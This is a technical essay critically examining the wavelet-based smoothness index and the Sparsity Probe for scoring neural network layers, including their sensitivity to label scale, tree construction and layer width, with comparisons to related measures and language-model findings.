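Multiplying every label by 10 does not change the tree's cuts, the grouping of the classes or the relative error after n terms. However, every norm becomes 2.5, and the curve becomes ten times as steep at every point. The curve enters the range of permitted angles only at τ = 1.80, and at τ = 2 it is still falling at a rate of 6.9. The average is now 1.90, and the score drops to α ≈ 0.03. If values of τ above 2 were allowed, the average would be about 2.30 and α would be negative.

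This is because an angle depends on the units of the axes. Stretching a graph vertically makes its slopes look steeper. The next table gives the scores for three trees whose squared norms all add up to 1.

| Wavelets | Labels divided by 10 | Labels as given | Labels multiplied by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of norm 1/2 | 1.50 | 0.64 | 0.09 |
| 16 of norm 1/4 | 0.81 | 0.32 | 0.03 |
| 64 of norm 1/8 | 0.55 | 0.19 | No score |

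The last entry is empty because the curve is too steep everywhere below τ = 2, which leaves nothing to average. Within each column, fewer wavelets give a higher score. This partly supports how Ben-Shaul and Dekel use the probe, because every layer of one network has the same labels and so belongs in the same column. Comparing scores between columns would be meaningless. For example, the tree with 64 wavelets scores 0.19 with the labels as given, twice the score of the tree with four wavelets when its labels are ten times larger.

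Even within one network, the choice of column can decide which of two layers looks simpler. With the labels as given, a tree with two wavelets of norm 1/2 and 4,096 of norm 0.0001 scores 0.49, better than the 0.32 of the tree with 16 equal wavelets. With the labels divided by 10, it scores 0.74, worse than the other tree's 0.81. Smaller labels shift the permitted slopes to smaller values of τ, where the thousands of tiny wavelets count for more. Neither ranking is wrong, since the first tree reaches a moderate error with far fewer terms but needs many more to reproduce its labels exactly. The scale of the labels determines which of these facts the score reflects.

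Changing the angle limits has the same effect as rescaling the labels, because multiplying the labels by 10 is equivalent to dividing both limiting slopes by 10. The limits of 0.1 and 0.4 radians are therefore a choice about which wavelets to count, with no special status in the theory.

The score also depends on how the labels are coded. Replacing one-hot codes, which are √2 apart, with the corners of a simplex that are 1 apart raises the score of the grouped cats and dogs from 1.36 to 1.56. The number of trees matters less. In Elisha and Dekel's formula for the τ-sparsity of a forest, three identical copies of the tree with 16 wavelets score 0.30, compared with 0.32 for one copy.

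### Does the code rescale the labels?

Dividing every norm by the overall spread of the labels would remove the dependence on scale, as would plotting the logarithm of N_τ instead of N_τ. With the logarithm, multiplying the labels by 10 would move the curve up without changing its slope. The result would still depend on the choice of angles, because the curve would still belong to a finite tree.

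The published formula includes no rescaling step. The guide that Ben-Shaul and Dekel provide with their code, which they call a "limited implementation" of the probe, doesn't mention one either. It lists the settings a user can change, including the number of trees, their depth and the lower limit for the angle. The upper limit is four times the lower one by default, which matches 0.1 and 0.4. The code could still contain a rescaling step, since a guide can leave out details. Anyone comparing scores across datasets or label codes would need to check that first.

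The guide describes one operation that changes the function being scored. If a layer has more than 2,500 features, by default the program reduces them to 2,500 with a truncated singular value decomposition. This method replaces the original features with weighted combinations of them, chosen to preserve as much of the feature vectors' total squared size as possible. The reduction makes large layers practical to score. In the CIFAR10 network described above, it would apply to the first convolution layer, which has 9,216 features, but not to the later ones.

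The reduction ignores the labels, so it can discard a weak feature that separates two classes. It can also make the labels look simpler, because a cut on one of the new combinations is a slanted cut through the original feature space and can replace many cuts along the original axes. If the program reduces one layer but not the next, part of the difference between their scores may come from the reduction.

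### Labels that the tree cannot separate

The two estimators also respond differently when a layer loses information. The line fit compares the wavelet sum with the correct labels, so any error that the tree cannot remove stays in σₙ. The angle method uses only the wavelets the tree produced.

Suppose a layer's only feature takes the values 0 and 1, and there are equal numbers of cats and dogs. If the feature is 0 for every cat and 1 for every dog, one cut separates the classes, and the two wavelets have norm 0.5 as before. The angle method gives a score of 1.36. Suppose a worse layer gives the wrong value to 10% of the cats and 10% of the dogs. The tree can still make only one cut, because it cannot separate images with the same feature value. The mean labels on the two sides are less extreme, so the wavelets shrink to norm 0.4. Smaller norms make the curve less steep, and the score rises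 to 1.49.

The worse layer therefore gets the better score, even though its root-mean-square error never falls below 0.42 and the better layer's error falls to zero. Exact ties like these are unlikely in a layer with hundreds of continuous features. But a 15-level limit can also stop a tree while some of its cells still contain several classes, and the angle method does not count the errors that remain in those cells.

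## What have measurements on trained networks found?

In networks that classify well, the index of the correct labels usually rises from the input to the last hidden layer. Elisha and Dekel first reported this in 2017, and Ben-Shaul and Dekel found the same pattern with the Sparsity Probe in 2021. Both papers study networks that are small by 2026 standards, each trained on at most 60,000 examples, and present most of their results as graphs.

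### The rise across layers

Elisha and Dekel scored three networks by fitting a line to the n-term errors. The first network classifies recorded city sounds from the Urban8K dataset. It has four fully connected layers, in which each feature depends on every feature in the previous layer. The index rose at each layer even though the network's accuracy was only 61%, so a rise across layers is not enough to show that a network performs well.

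The second was the CIFAR10 network with two convolution layers and two ordinary ones, which classifies 86% of test images correctly. After 20 epochs (passes through the training set), the index already rose from layer to layer. By 50 epochs, both the index and the accuracy had increased.

The third network has a similar design and classifies handwritten digits from MNIST. After 100 epochs, it classified 99.51% of the training images correctly, and its index rose at every layer.

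Part of this rise is expected. Training adjusts the last hidden layer until weighted sums of its features give the correct label for most training images, so the labels should be simpler there than in the raw pixels. The index also rises steadily through the earlier layers, which is more informative because training does not reward those layers directly.

The 2024 survey by Ben Shaul and Dekel restates the layer-by-layer rise as the main result of this line of work, but only for "well-performing trained networks".

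### Randomised labels

Elisha and Dekel also tested whether the index could reveal wrong labels in a training set. They gave random labels to between 10% and 40% of the images in MNIST and CIFAR10, trained a network on the result, and scored the last hidden layer against the altered labels. The table also lists how much each index implies the error falls as the number of wavelets increases from 10 to 1,000, the range used for the fit.

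| Labels replaced | MNIST index | Implied fall in error | CIFAR10 index | Implied fall in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.28 | 72% | 0.204 | 61% |
| 10% | 0.106 | 39% | 0.072 | 28% |
| 20% | 0.084 | 32% | 0.053 | 22% |
| 30% | 0.052 | 21% | 0.051 | 21% |
| 40% | 0.03 | 13% | 0.003 | 1% |

The index falls with every increase in noise, and most of the fall comes with the first 10%. On CIFAR10, the index is almost the same at 20% and 30% noise. The paper's table gives one number per setting with no measure of spread, so it is hard to tell whether the index really levels off there.

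Wrong labels make the target function complex whatever the network does, so these results do not establish that noisy training damages a network's features. A perfect layer would gather each of the ten MNIST digits into its own cell. If 40% of the 60,000 labels were redrawn at random, 36% would be wrong, because one redrawn label in ten happens to be correct. Twenty wavelets are enough to separate the ten digits, but with one-hot labels they leave a root-mean-square error of 0.759, since every cell still contains wrong labels. If each of the next 980 wavelets corrects one image, the error falls only to 0.744, and the index over that range is about 0.005. With clean labels, the same layer would reach zero error within the first twenty wavelets.

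Scoring the features of the network trained on noisy labels against the original, correct labels would separate the two explanations, but Elisha and Dekel did not do this. If the index returned to about 0.28 on MNIST, the features would be as good as before, and the low score would come entirely from scoring them against noisy labels. If the index stayed low, training on noisy labels would have harmed the features.

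A large enough network can memorise even random labels, and it might then group images by their given labels, right or wrong, which could make the index high. The low values in the table mean that these networks either had not memorised the wrong labels or had memorised them in a way that trees cannot use. The networks' training accuracy would help decide between these explanations, but the paper reports it only for clean MNIST.

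For detecting bad labels, it doesn't matter whether the complexity comes from the labels or the features, but a low index has no fixed meaning without a clean dataset for comparison. An unfamiliar dataset with an index of 0.1 could have 10% of its labels wrong, or it could have correct labels and be difficult to classify.

### Deeper networks and unsuitable ones

In the Sparsity Probe experiments, Ben-Shaul and Dekel trained each network three times from different random starting weights and averaged the three scores. They scored the input and the intermediate layers but not the final output.

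Their first experiment tested the effect of depth by comparing VGG-13, VGG-16 and VGG-19, convolutional networks named for their number of layers with trained weights. After 100 epochs on CIFAR10, the deeper networks generally scored higher, but VGG-19 scored only slightly higher than VGG-16, and their test accuracies were also similar. Between epochs 50 and 100, VGG-19's scores rose mostly in the last layers.

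In the VGG networks, the index rose overall but usually dipped after max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small block of neighbouring values. Ben-Shaul and Dekel attribute the dip to the operation itself, which is coarse and has no trained weights.

The released program's default limit of 2,500 features per layer may be another reason for one of the dips. In the usual VGG design for images of 32 by 32 pixels, the fourth pooling step reduces the representation from 8,192 features to 2,048. The program would therefore cut along combined features before this step and along single features after it. If the experiments used the default limit, the score could fall at this step even if the features were no worse.

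A second experiment compared a good and a bad network design on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey images of clothing. The good design was a reduced ResNet-18, a residual network in which each block of layers adds its output to its input. Its index rose, mainly towards the end. The bad design alternated convolution layers with fully connected ones and rearranged each fully connected output into a square for the next convolution. This defeats the purpose of convolution, because neighbouring entries in the square have no particular relation to each other. The index of this design fell from layer to layer.

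The third experiment applies the same idea to the input. A Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of waves, each with a size and a position (its phase). Ben-Shaul and Dekel trained networks to recognise MNIST digits from the sizes alone. A convolutional network had very low test accuracy, and its index did not improve through the layers. A fully connected network, which does not assume that neighbouring inputs belong together, had better index scores and accuracy.

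### Finding faults without test data

The most practical use claimed for the probe is locating a fault in a network using only the training set. Ben-Shaul and Dekel tested this on MNIST-1D, in which each digit is a one-dimensional signal instead of an image, using a network with seven convolution layers. During normal training, the network's index increased over the epochs and the rise spread more evenly across the layers. They then changed one feature of the design at a time.

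| Change | Effect on the index |
|---|---|
| Batch size (images per training step) of 64, 128 or 512 | Highest for 64, slightly lower for 128, clearly lower for 512 |
| Nonlinear function: ReLU, leaky ReLU, GELU, sigmoid or a 0/1 step | Highest for ReLU, close behind for its two variants, far lower for the sigmoid; with the step, it falls through the layers |
| Stride of the fourth layer raised from 2 to 5 | Sharp drop at the fourth layer, slow recovery afterwards, lower values in the first three |
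| Batch normalisation in only the first few layers | Rises with each layer that has it |

ReLU is the function max(a, 0), and leaky ReLU and GELU are close variants. Batch normalisation rescales a layer's values to a standard mean and spread within each batch. In the tests of batch size, nonlinear function and normalisation, the ranking by index agreed with the ranking by test accuracy. A random ranking of the five nonlinear functions would have a 1 in 120 chance of agreeing exactly.

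The stride is the number of positions a filter moves between readings. The filters in the fourth layer cover three positions, so a stride of 5 skips two of every five positions. The probe is most useful in this case because it scores each layer and could show where the information was lost. Ben-Shaul and Dekel say it pinpoints "the exact location where the network fails".

The first three layers also scored lower than in the normal network, although their design had not changed. Ben-Shaul and Dekel explain that the training signal travels backwards from the output and the fourth layer blocks it, so the earlier layers learn less. That is plausible, but the low early scores make the fault harder to locate. Someone who did not know where it was would see low scores from the start and would have to look for the sharpest drop. The experiment also used a fault whose position was known in advance.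 A stronger test would hide faults in random layers and count how often the probe finds them.

Three training runs give only a rough estimate of variation. If the scores of repeated runs follow a bell curve, the 95% confidence interval for the average of three extends about 2.5 standard deviations on either side, with the standard deviation estimated from the same three runs. Large differences, such as the one between ReLU and the step function, could easily exceed this uncertainty. The slight advantage of a batch size of 64 over 128 is much less certain.

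The larger problem is that Ben-Shaul and Dekel compare their scores with test accuracy rather than with the training loss, so it is unclear how much the probe reveals beyond that loss. The training loss, the quantity that training minimises, also needs no test data, and it would reveal several of these faults. For example, the step function has zero slope everywhere except at the jump, so standard training cannot pass a signal back through it, and the layers before it stay close to their random starting weights. A programmer would probably notice the poor training loss first.

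To predict performance on new data, the probe would have to distinguish networks that fit the training set equally well but differ on the test set. A high score on training images might even be a sign of worse performance on new data. Ciceri, Cassani and colleagues (2023), in *Inversion dynamics of class manifolds in deep learning reveals tradeoffs underlying generalisation*, argue that separating the classes too strongly can lead to overfitting, in which a network learns peculiarities of its training examples. They say that good performance on new data requires features shared across examples, which involve some mixing of classes.

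### Linear probes and clustering

A linear probe is easier to compute than the index and needs no wavelets, but Ben-Shaul and Dekel argue that it misses classes separated by curved boundaries. They demonstrate this on three artificial datasets, each with two features and two classes that no straight line separates. The classes wind around each other in Spiral, one surrounds the other in Circles, and a curved boundary divides a single cloud of points in Gaussian Quantiles. The estimated τ* was 0.98 for Spiral, 0.93 for Circles and 0.99 for Gaussian Quantiles, which corresponds to indices of 0.52, 0.58 and 0.51.

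Ben-Shaul and Dekel compare these values with their lemma that τ* is at most 1 for regions of the plane with smooth boundaries. The agreement is weaker support than it appears, because the exact τ* of any finite tree is 0 and the estimates near 1 depend on the scale of the labels. The experiment does show that the probe can assign a moderate score to classes that a linear probe cannot separate.

A measure that recognises curved separation is useful in an early layer, because the rest of the network can still unwind a spiral. But only weighted sums of the features follow the last hidden layer, so a network with a spiral there could not classify correctly, and a low score from a linear probe would be appropriate. The two kinds of probe were compared only on the artificial data, so the comparison does not show how often their scores would differ on the layers of a real network.

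Ben-Shaul and Dekel also used clustering to score each layer of the two Fashion-MNIST networks. They ran k-means, an algorithm that divides points into a given number of groups around central points, to form ten groups. They then used five standard indices to compare these groups with the ten types of clothing. One of these, the adjusted Rand index, measures how often two groupings agree on whether a pair of images belongs together, corrected for chance.

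The correlation between the Sparsity Probe's score and the clustering indices was between 0.93 and 0.96 across the layers of the good network, and between −0.39 and −0.43 in the bad network. Ben-Shaul and Dekel conclude that the clustering indices do not detect how the bad network's features deteriorate.

The negative correlations could also mean that the probe is the faulty measure. The bad network's poor test accuracy doesn't show which measure is right, because it applies to the whole network and the measures disagree about the order of its layers. A third measure, such as the accuracy of a new classifier trained on each layer, would help. The correlations also come from a small number of layers. With ten layers, a correlation would have to exceed 0.63 in size to be significant at the usual 5% level. The five indices aren't five separate confirmations, since they all use the same k-means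 groups.

In the good network, the wavelet probe and k-means agree strongly. If k-means gives nearly the same ranking of layers with much less computation, the wavelet probe is worth computing mainly when the classes form complicated shapes or several separate clusters.

### Class centres

In 2020, Papyan, Han and Donoho described neural collapse, a pattern that appears when training continues after the network classifies every training example correctly. In the last layer, the features of each class converge towards their mean, and the network ends up assigning each input to the class with the nearest mean.

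Ben-Shaul and Dekel (2022), in *Nearest Class-Center Simplification through Intermediate Layers*, extended this idea to earlier layers. At each layer they computed the mean feature vector of every class and assigned each image to the nearest mean. The mismatch is the percentage of images for which this assignment differs from the network's final prediction. The table gives the mismatch on test images for residual networks after 350 epochs. The four stages are successive groups of blocks, and average pooling produces the features that go to the output layer.

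| Dataset | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 | After average pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 15.6% | 10.1% | 4.0% | 0.3% | 0.01% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 26.4% | 21.2% | 16.6% | 9.0% | 0.1% |
| CIFAR10 | 52.9% | 40.8% | 25.6% | 10.2% | 0.4% |
| STL10 | 59.8% | 57.0% | 51.4% | 15.3% | 0.4% |
| CIFAR100 | 76.6% | 69.8% | 58.6% | 37.8% | 5.2% |

The mismatch falls at every step on all five datasets, so the layer-by-layer improvement does not depend on wavelets or trees. The early layers also do worse on the harder datasets, which fits the idea that harder datasets need more processing.

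However, this measure compares a layer with the network's prediction, which may be wrong. On STL10, a set of photographs in ten classes, the mismatch between the last features (after average pooling) and the prediction is only 0.4%, although the network's test accuracy is 54%. The wavelet index avoids this problem by using the correct labels. On training images that the network has learned perfectly, the predictions and the correct labels are the same.

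Ben-Shaul and Dekel also tested whether tighter classes in the intermediate layers improve a network. They added a training penalty that pulls each example's features towards the mean of its class. At the end of training, test scores were 0.06 to 4.3 points higher with the penalty on all nine datasets, five of images and four of text. This is more direct evidence than a correlation, because they changed the geometry of the layers and observed the result. But they chose the penalty's strength and starting layer using the test set, which tends to exaggerate the gain.

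Measures based on class means can miss differences between classes that the index detects. Suppose a layer has one feature, whose value is 0.1 for half the cats, 0.9 for the other half and 0.5 for all the dogs. Both classes have a mean of 0.5, so the nearest-mean rule cannot tell them apart, but a tree can separate them with two cuts.

### A law of data separation

In *A Law of Data Separation in Deep Learning*, He and Su (2022) measured how well each layer separates the classes. Their "separation fuzziness" compares the spread of examples around their class means with the spread of the class means themselves, so a lower value means better separation. In fully connected networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, each layer multiplied the fuzziness by roughly the same factor, so its logarithm fell almost linearly with the layer number, with a correlation between −0.997 and −1.

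In one network with 20 layers, each layer multiplied the fuzziness by 0.818. At this rate, the fuzziness halves about every three and a half layers, and about 2% is left after 19 layers. The pattern emerged after about 100 epochs in a network of this depth. Before training, the fuzziness could increase from layer to layer, so the improvement with depth is a result of training.

The law also held approximately in VGG-13 on CIFAR10, a combination that the Sparsity Probe covers. Two quite different measures therefore both show that the classes become easier to separate with depth. In residual networks, the law held from block to block but not from layer to layer.

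He and Su also compared two networks trained to about the same training loss and accuracy, a kind of comparison that is missing for the Sparsity Probe. They froze part of one network during training. The law held in the normally trained network, which had a test accuracy of 23.85%, and failed in the partly frozen one, which had 19.67%. This is only one pair of networks, and both performed poorly. He and Su add that some networks do well on test data without following the law, and that the law no longer holds when they remove batch normalisation.

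Shi, Pan and Dokmanić (2024), in *Spring-block theory of feature learning in deep neural networks*, examined why many networks don't follow the law. They varied the strength of the nonlinearity and the amount of randomness in training, which increases with smaller batches, higher learning rates and noisier data. The last layers did most of the separating when nonlinearity was strong and randomness was low, and the first layers did when nonlinearity was weak and randomness was high. On MNIST, averaged over ten runs, test accuracy was highest when the layers contributed equally to the separation.

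One model represents a deep network as a chain of blocks joined by springs and pulled from one end. The stretch of each spring stands for the separation a layer contributes, and friction stands for nonlinearity. Friction keeps the pull from reaching the far springs, while random shaking helps spread it along the chain. In one convolutional network whose last layers contributed most of the separation, adding randomness evened out the separation across layers and improved test accuracy, as the model predicts.

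Shi and colleagues use a different measure from the wavelet index, but their result suggests that a low score should not be quickly blamed on a particular layer. If a network's index rises only near the last layer, as in the ResNet on Fashion-MNIST, its early layers may not be at fault. Its training may have involved too little randomness for the layers to contribute evenly. Changing the batch size or learning rate could then change the index at each layer without any change in the architecture.

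### The middle layers of language models

Neither the 2017 nor the 2021 paper scores a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The closest evidence from the same research group is the class-centre study, which includes BERT, a transformer that reads a whole text at once. Ben-Shaul and Dekel trained it further on four text-classification tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical, and found that the mismatch was lower in deeper layers, as in the image networks. But the law of data separation did not hold for BERT. He and Su suggest that its layers learn features of individual words more than of whole sentences.

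Results on larger language models appear to contradict the idea that features keep improving with depth. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) tested the features from every layer of several language models on 32 tasks, including classifying texts and grouping similar ones. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the final layer. The average advantage ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle.

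*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) reviews experiments that compare the features of language models with recordings of human brain activity. In many of these experiments, features from intermediate layers match the recordings most closely.

These findings concern a different function from the one in the wavelet experiments. Elisha, Ben-Shaul and Dekel scored image networks against the labels the networks were trained to predict. The models in the 32 tasks had learned mostly to predict words, but the tasks used other labels. A layer can make one function of its features simpler while making another more complicated, so the best layer depends on the labels. For example, the final layers of a language model may specialise in predicting the next word and lose information about the text's topic.

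In *A Law of Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, He and Su (2024) tested how well a linear formula could predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from the features at each layer. The fraction of variation left unexplained fell by about the same factor at every layer, up to the last. The pattern appeared in models including GPT-2, Llama 3 and Mistral 7B. Predictions of the current or previous token from the same features got worse with depth. BERT did not follow the pattern on next-token prediction, but it approximately did on its own training task, filling in missing words.

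This measurement should be treated with some caution because the formula predicts each token's number in the model's vocabulary, so tokens 500 and 501 count as close even if their meanings are unrelated. The improvement can also be small. In GPT-1 the factor was about 0.993 per layer, so the unexplained fraction fell by only about 7% from the first of its 12 layers to the last.

Skean and colleagues favour another explanation. They argue that autoregressive training, in which a model learns to predict each item in a sequence from the ones before it, leads the model to compress information in its middle layers. They tested the idea on five vision transformers using ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Accuracy increased up to the final layers in four of them, but peaked in the middle in the fifth, AIM, which predicts an image piece by piece.

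Neither explanation covers every case. BERT is not autoregressive, but its middle layers also did best. BEiT and MAE, two of the vision models that improved up to the last layer, learned by reconstructing hidden parts of images, without class labels. So a difference between the training target and the scored labels does not always favour the middle layers.

The wavelet index could help test these explanations, since it can be computed for any set of labels. One could score each layer of a language model, using the topics of texts as labels, and check whether the index peaks in the middle layers, where the features work best. If the index instead kept rising to the last layer, it would be a poor guide for choosing features.

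Scoring features for next-token prediction would be harder. If a vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and the sample contains 50,000 positions, each token appears once on average, so a tree has very few examples of each token to group. Many texts also have several reasonable continuations. This variation would act like the randomised labels in the 2017 experiment and could keep the index low at every layer, however good the features were.

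## What must hold for the score to measure simplicity?

The wavelet score of a layer depends on the decision trees used to compute it as well as on the labels. In a 2017 talk, Elisha listed several weaknesses of decision trees, including cuts restricted to the main axes, greedy construction and the need for more samples in higher dimensions. Any of these can lower a layer's score even when the labels are no more complicated. The choice of norm and the sample size also affect the score.

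### Boundaries at an angle

Suppose a layer has two features whose values fill the unit square evenly, and the label is 1 where the first feature exceeds 0.5. One cut on the first feature separates the classes, so the smoothness index is infinite. If we rotate the boundary by 45 degrees, so that the label is 1 where the second feature exceeds the first, the index drops to 1/2. A linear probe separates the classes perfectly in both cases.

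The index drops because a tree that cuts one feature at a time can only approximate a diagonal with a staircase. If the tree divides the square into m columns of equal width and cuts each column at the height where the diagonal crosses its middle, it gets two triangles wrong in each column. Each pair of triangles has a combined area of 1/(4m²), so the mean-square error is 1/(4m). The root-mean-square error is 0.05 with 100 columns, and halving it takes a total of 400.

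No other set of boxes has a better exponent. If a box contains a stretch of the diagonal of horizontal length ℓ, it also contains the square that has this stretch as its diagonal. Half of that square has label 1 and half has label 0, so any constant prediction leaves a squared error of at least ℓ²/4 on it. The lengths sum to 1, and the sum of their squares is smallest when they are equal, so n boxes leave a mean-square error of at least 1/(4n).

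The penalty for a slanted boundary grows with the number of features. If the examples filled the cube and a flat boundary slanted across all 192 features of the last hidden layer in the CIFAR10 network, the formula for smooth boundaries would give an index of about 0.0026. Training encourages this kind of boundary because the output layer computes weighted sums of the features, so a last hidden layer could separate the classes perfectly and still score close to zero.

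A gap between the classes reduces the penalty. If no example in the square lies within a vertical distance of 0.1 of the diagonal, a staircase of five columns separates the classes completely. The staircase takes nine cuts instead of one, and the index is infinite again.

In many dimensions, however, a wide gap between two classes can be hard to see along any single feature. Suppose the classes form round clouds in 192 dimensions, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in every direction and centres 1.39 apart. If the centres differ in only one feature, a cut halfway between them misclassifies fewer than one example in a billion. If the same distance is spread equally over all 192 features, the centres differ by 0.1 in each, and the best cut on a single feature misclassifies 31% of the examples. A linear probe does equally well in both cases.

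Axis-parallel cuts make sense if individual neurons correspond to meaningful properties of the input. Training may line up useful directions with neurons because a function such as max(a, 0) acts on each neuron separately, so rotating the features before applying it changes the result. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* tested this in language models, using linear probes, each limited to a few neurons, to detect more than 100 properties of the input. Early layers represented many properties through combinations of neurons, while middle layers had neurons that seemed dedicated to higher-level properties of the context.

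This difference between layers could distort a comparison of their scores. If a property is spread over 20 neurons in an early layer and has its own neuron in a middle layer, the score will rise between them even if a linear probe predicts the property equally well from both. Recomputing the scores after randomly rotating each layer's features would show how much of the rise comes from alignment with neurons, because rotation doesn't change what an unrestricted linear probe can separate.

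Elisha and Dekel acknowledge that cutting along the axes may lower the index, and they note that their theory also covers trees with slanted cuts. Searching for slanted cuts is much harder because there are far more of them. A vertical or horizontal line can divide 50,000 points in the plane in about 100,000 ways, while a line at any angle can divide them in over a billion.

Slanted cuts can also make meaningless labels look simple. Thomas Cover showed in 1965 that a flat surface can almost certainly separate randomly labelled points in general position if there are well under twice as many points as features. The first convolution layer of the CIFAR10 network has 9,216 features, so a single slanted cut could probably separate 10,000 images randomly assigned one of two labels. Slanted cuts would therefore need a limit, such as a maximum number of features per cut, or a test on images not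 used to choose them.

Another remedy is to change the class of functions that counts as simple. Lee, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Contraction for Sparse Neural Networks in Besov Spaces with Intrinsic Dimensionality*, treat a rotated function as a rotation followed by a simple function. Their theory of neural networks covers such compositions, so it treats a diagonal boundary as about as simple as a vertical one. A tree that splits on the original features has no step that could undo the rotation.

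### Patterns that no single cut reveals

The exclusive-or of two features is 1 when exactly one of them exceeds 0.5. This function is constant on each quarter of the unit square, and no first cut reduces its variance. The best tree still represents it exactly with only three cuts. The first cut produces wavelets of norm zero, and the other two produce four wavelets of norm 1/4, so the index is infinite.

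A greedy tree may never find these cuts if the layer has many other features. No cut looks useful at first, so chance variations in the sample determine which feature the tree cuts. With 1,000 features, each cut has about a 1 in 500 chance of using one of the two relevant ones, and about 97% of paths with 15 such cuts miss both. The tree then fits the labels only in its smallest cells, where it memorises individual examples, much as it would with random labels.

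As with the alternating cats and dogs, the variation in the labels is then spread over many small wavelets, so the τ-sparsity is high even though four wavelets would be enough. A larger forest helps little, because every tree in it lacks a useful first cut.

Xu, Ghosh and Tan (2026), in *On the Statistical Optimality of Optimal Decision Trees*, study trees that have the lowest training error of all trees of a given size. Finding such a tree is NP-hard, but they report that advances in optimisation and computing power have made the search practical in some applications. These trees are more accurate than greedily built trees with the same number of final cells.

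Their main theorem for regression compares the optimal tree found from n examples with the best possible tree of L final cells. With high probability, the found tree's mean-square distance from the true function is at most a constant times

E_L + L·ln(nd)/n,

where E_L is the smallest distance that any tree with L cells can achieve, d is the number of features, and the constant depends on the size of the function and the noise. For the exclusive-or, E_L is zero once L reaches 4. With 1,000 features and 50,000 examples, the remaining term is about 0.0014. If we knew the right cells in advance, the corresponding term would be L/n, so the price of searching for them is a factor of ln(nd), or about 18.

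The logarithm comes from counting trees. There are at most nd possible cuts at each step, so at most (nd)^L ways to divide the examples into L cells. For four cells, this bound is about 6 × 10^30, but specifying one division takes only 102 bits.

E_L is useful for scoring a layer because it depends on the function and the distribution of examples, not on how an algorithm grows its trees. One could plot the error of the best tree against L and compare the curves between layers. But the theorem by Xu and colleagues bounds prediction error and does not estimate τ-sparsity or the smoothness index. The exact search also becomes harder as L grows, and a fit over 1,000 wavelets needs trees with hundreds of cells.

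Until such searches are practical for whole layers, greedy trees can prove that a short description of the labels exists, by reproducing them with a few large wavelets, but cannot rule one out. The algorithm may produce a tree with thousands of small wavelets only because it missed a better one.

How much this matters depends on the layer. In the last hidden layer, a low score for an exclusive-or would be justified, as it would for a spiral. In an earlier layer, an exclusive-or need not be a flaw, because two neurons in the next layer are enough to resolve it.

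### Layers of different width

Elisha and Dekel claim that rescaling every feature to run from 0 to 1 makes the indices of different layers comparable. Their theorems partly support this claim, since the constants in the error bound don't depend on the number of features, and appending zeros to every feature vector leaves the τ-sparsity unchanged. But the exponent can change when a boundary involves more features.

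The table applies the formula for smooth boundaries, 1/(2(d − 1)), to the layers of the CIFAR10 network. This assumes that examples fill the cube and that a curved boundary passes through it in all d dimensions.

| Layer | Features | Index of a curved boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 1,728 | 0.00029 |
| First convolution layer | 9,216 | 0.00005 |
| Second convolution layer | 2,304 | 0.00022 |
| First ordinary layer | 384 | 0.0013 |
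| Second ordinary layer | 192 | 0.0026 |

The index rises by a factor of 48 from the first convolution layer to the last ordinary one, although the shape of the boundary has not improved. Many image classifiers become narrower towards the output, so this effect could produce a rise like the one Elisha and Dekel attribute to better features.

The measured index of the last layer was 0.204, which is 78 times the value in the table. A curved boundary would have this index in about 3.5 dimensions. The examples therefore don't behave as if they filled a 192-dimensional cube. The classes may have gaps between them, the labels may depend on only a few directions, or the examples may lie near a low-dimensional surface.

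Lee and colleagues analyse functions that vary more in some directions than in others. If a function has smoothness s₁ in the first feature, s₂ in the second and so on, its overall smoothness is

s̃ = 1/(1/s₁ + 1/s₂ + … + 1/s_d).

When all the values equal s, s̃ is s/d, the same smoothness per dimension that determines the wavelet rate. Suppose a function of 1,000 features has smoothness 1 in one feature and 1,000 in each of the others. Then s̃ is about 0.5, the same as for a function of two features with smoothness 1 in each. If the smoothness were 1 in all 1,000 features, s̃ would be 0.001. A wide layer can therefore have a high index if the labels depend strongly on only a few features.

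The theorems of Lee and colleagues assume that the examples have a bounded density in the cube, so they do not cover examples that lie exactly on a thin surface. Liao and Maggioni (2016) study that case in *Adaptive Geometric Multiscale Approximations for Intrinsically Low-dimensional Data*. They build a tree from the data in which each cell is a piece of the surface, and they approximate each piece with a flat one. The number of cells at scale j is at most of order 2^(jd), where d is the dimension of the surface, not the space around it.

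For surfaces of dimension d ≥ 3, the mean-square error with n examples is of order (ln n/n)^(2s/(2s+d−2)), where s measures the regularity of the data. With d = 3 and s = 2, the exponent is 0.8 whether the surrounding space has 10 dimensions or 10,000. The result concerns the positions of the examples and doesn't use labels.

The same counting applies to labels. Let d now be the dimension of the surface. A smooth class boundary within the surface meets about 2^(j(d−1)) of the 2^(jd) cells at scale j, and each cell holds about a fraction 2^(−jd) of the examples. The earlier calculation then gives an index of 1/(2(d − 1)). Low-dimensional data can therefore make layers of very different width comparable, but only if the wavelet norms use the fraction of examples in a cell instead of the cell's volume.

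Even then, the index can rise either because the classes are arranged more simply or because the data has fewer dimensions. If a layer reduces the data from ten dimensions to five, the index of a curved boundary rises from 0.056 to 0.125, even though the boundary is still curved. The higher score is correct, because the labels take fewer terms, but it isn't evidence that the classes are straighter or better separated. Reporting an estimate of the data's dimension next to each score would help distinguish the two causes.

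### Volume or number of examples

The theory uses a cell's volume to calculate the norm of its wavelet, whereas the errors in the line fit are averages over training examples. The two agree only when the examples are spread evenly through the cube.

A single unusual example can make a cell's volume very different from its share of the examples. Suppose one image has the value 100 for a feature, and the other values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Rescaling the feature to run from 0 to 1 squeezes those other values into the range from 0 to 0.01. If the label changes between 0 and 1 halfway through that range, the cut is at 0.005, and the cell to its left has half the examples but only 0.5% of the volume. The norm of that cell's wavelet is 0.035 when computed from volume and 0.354 when computed from share of examples. Without the unusual image, both would be 0.354.

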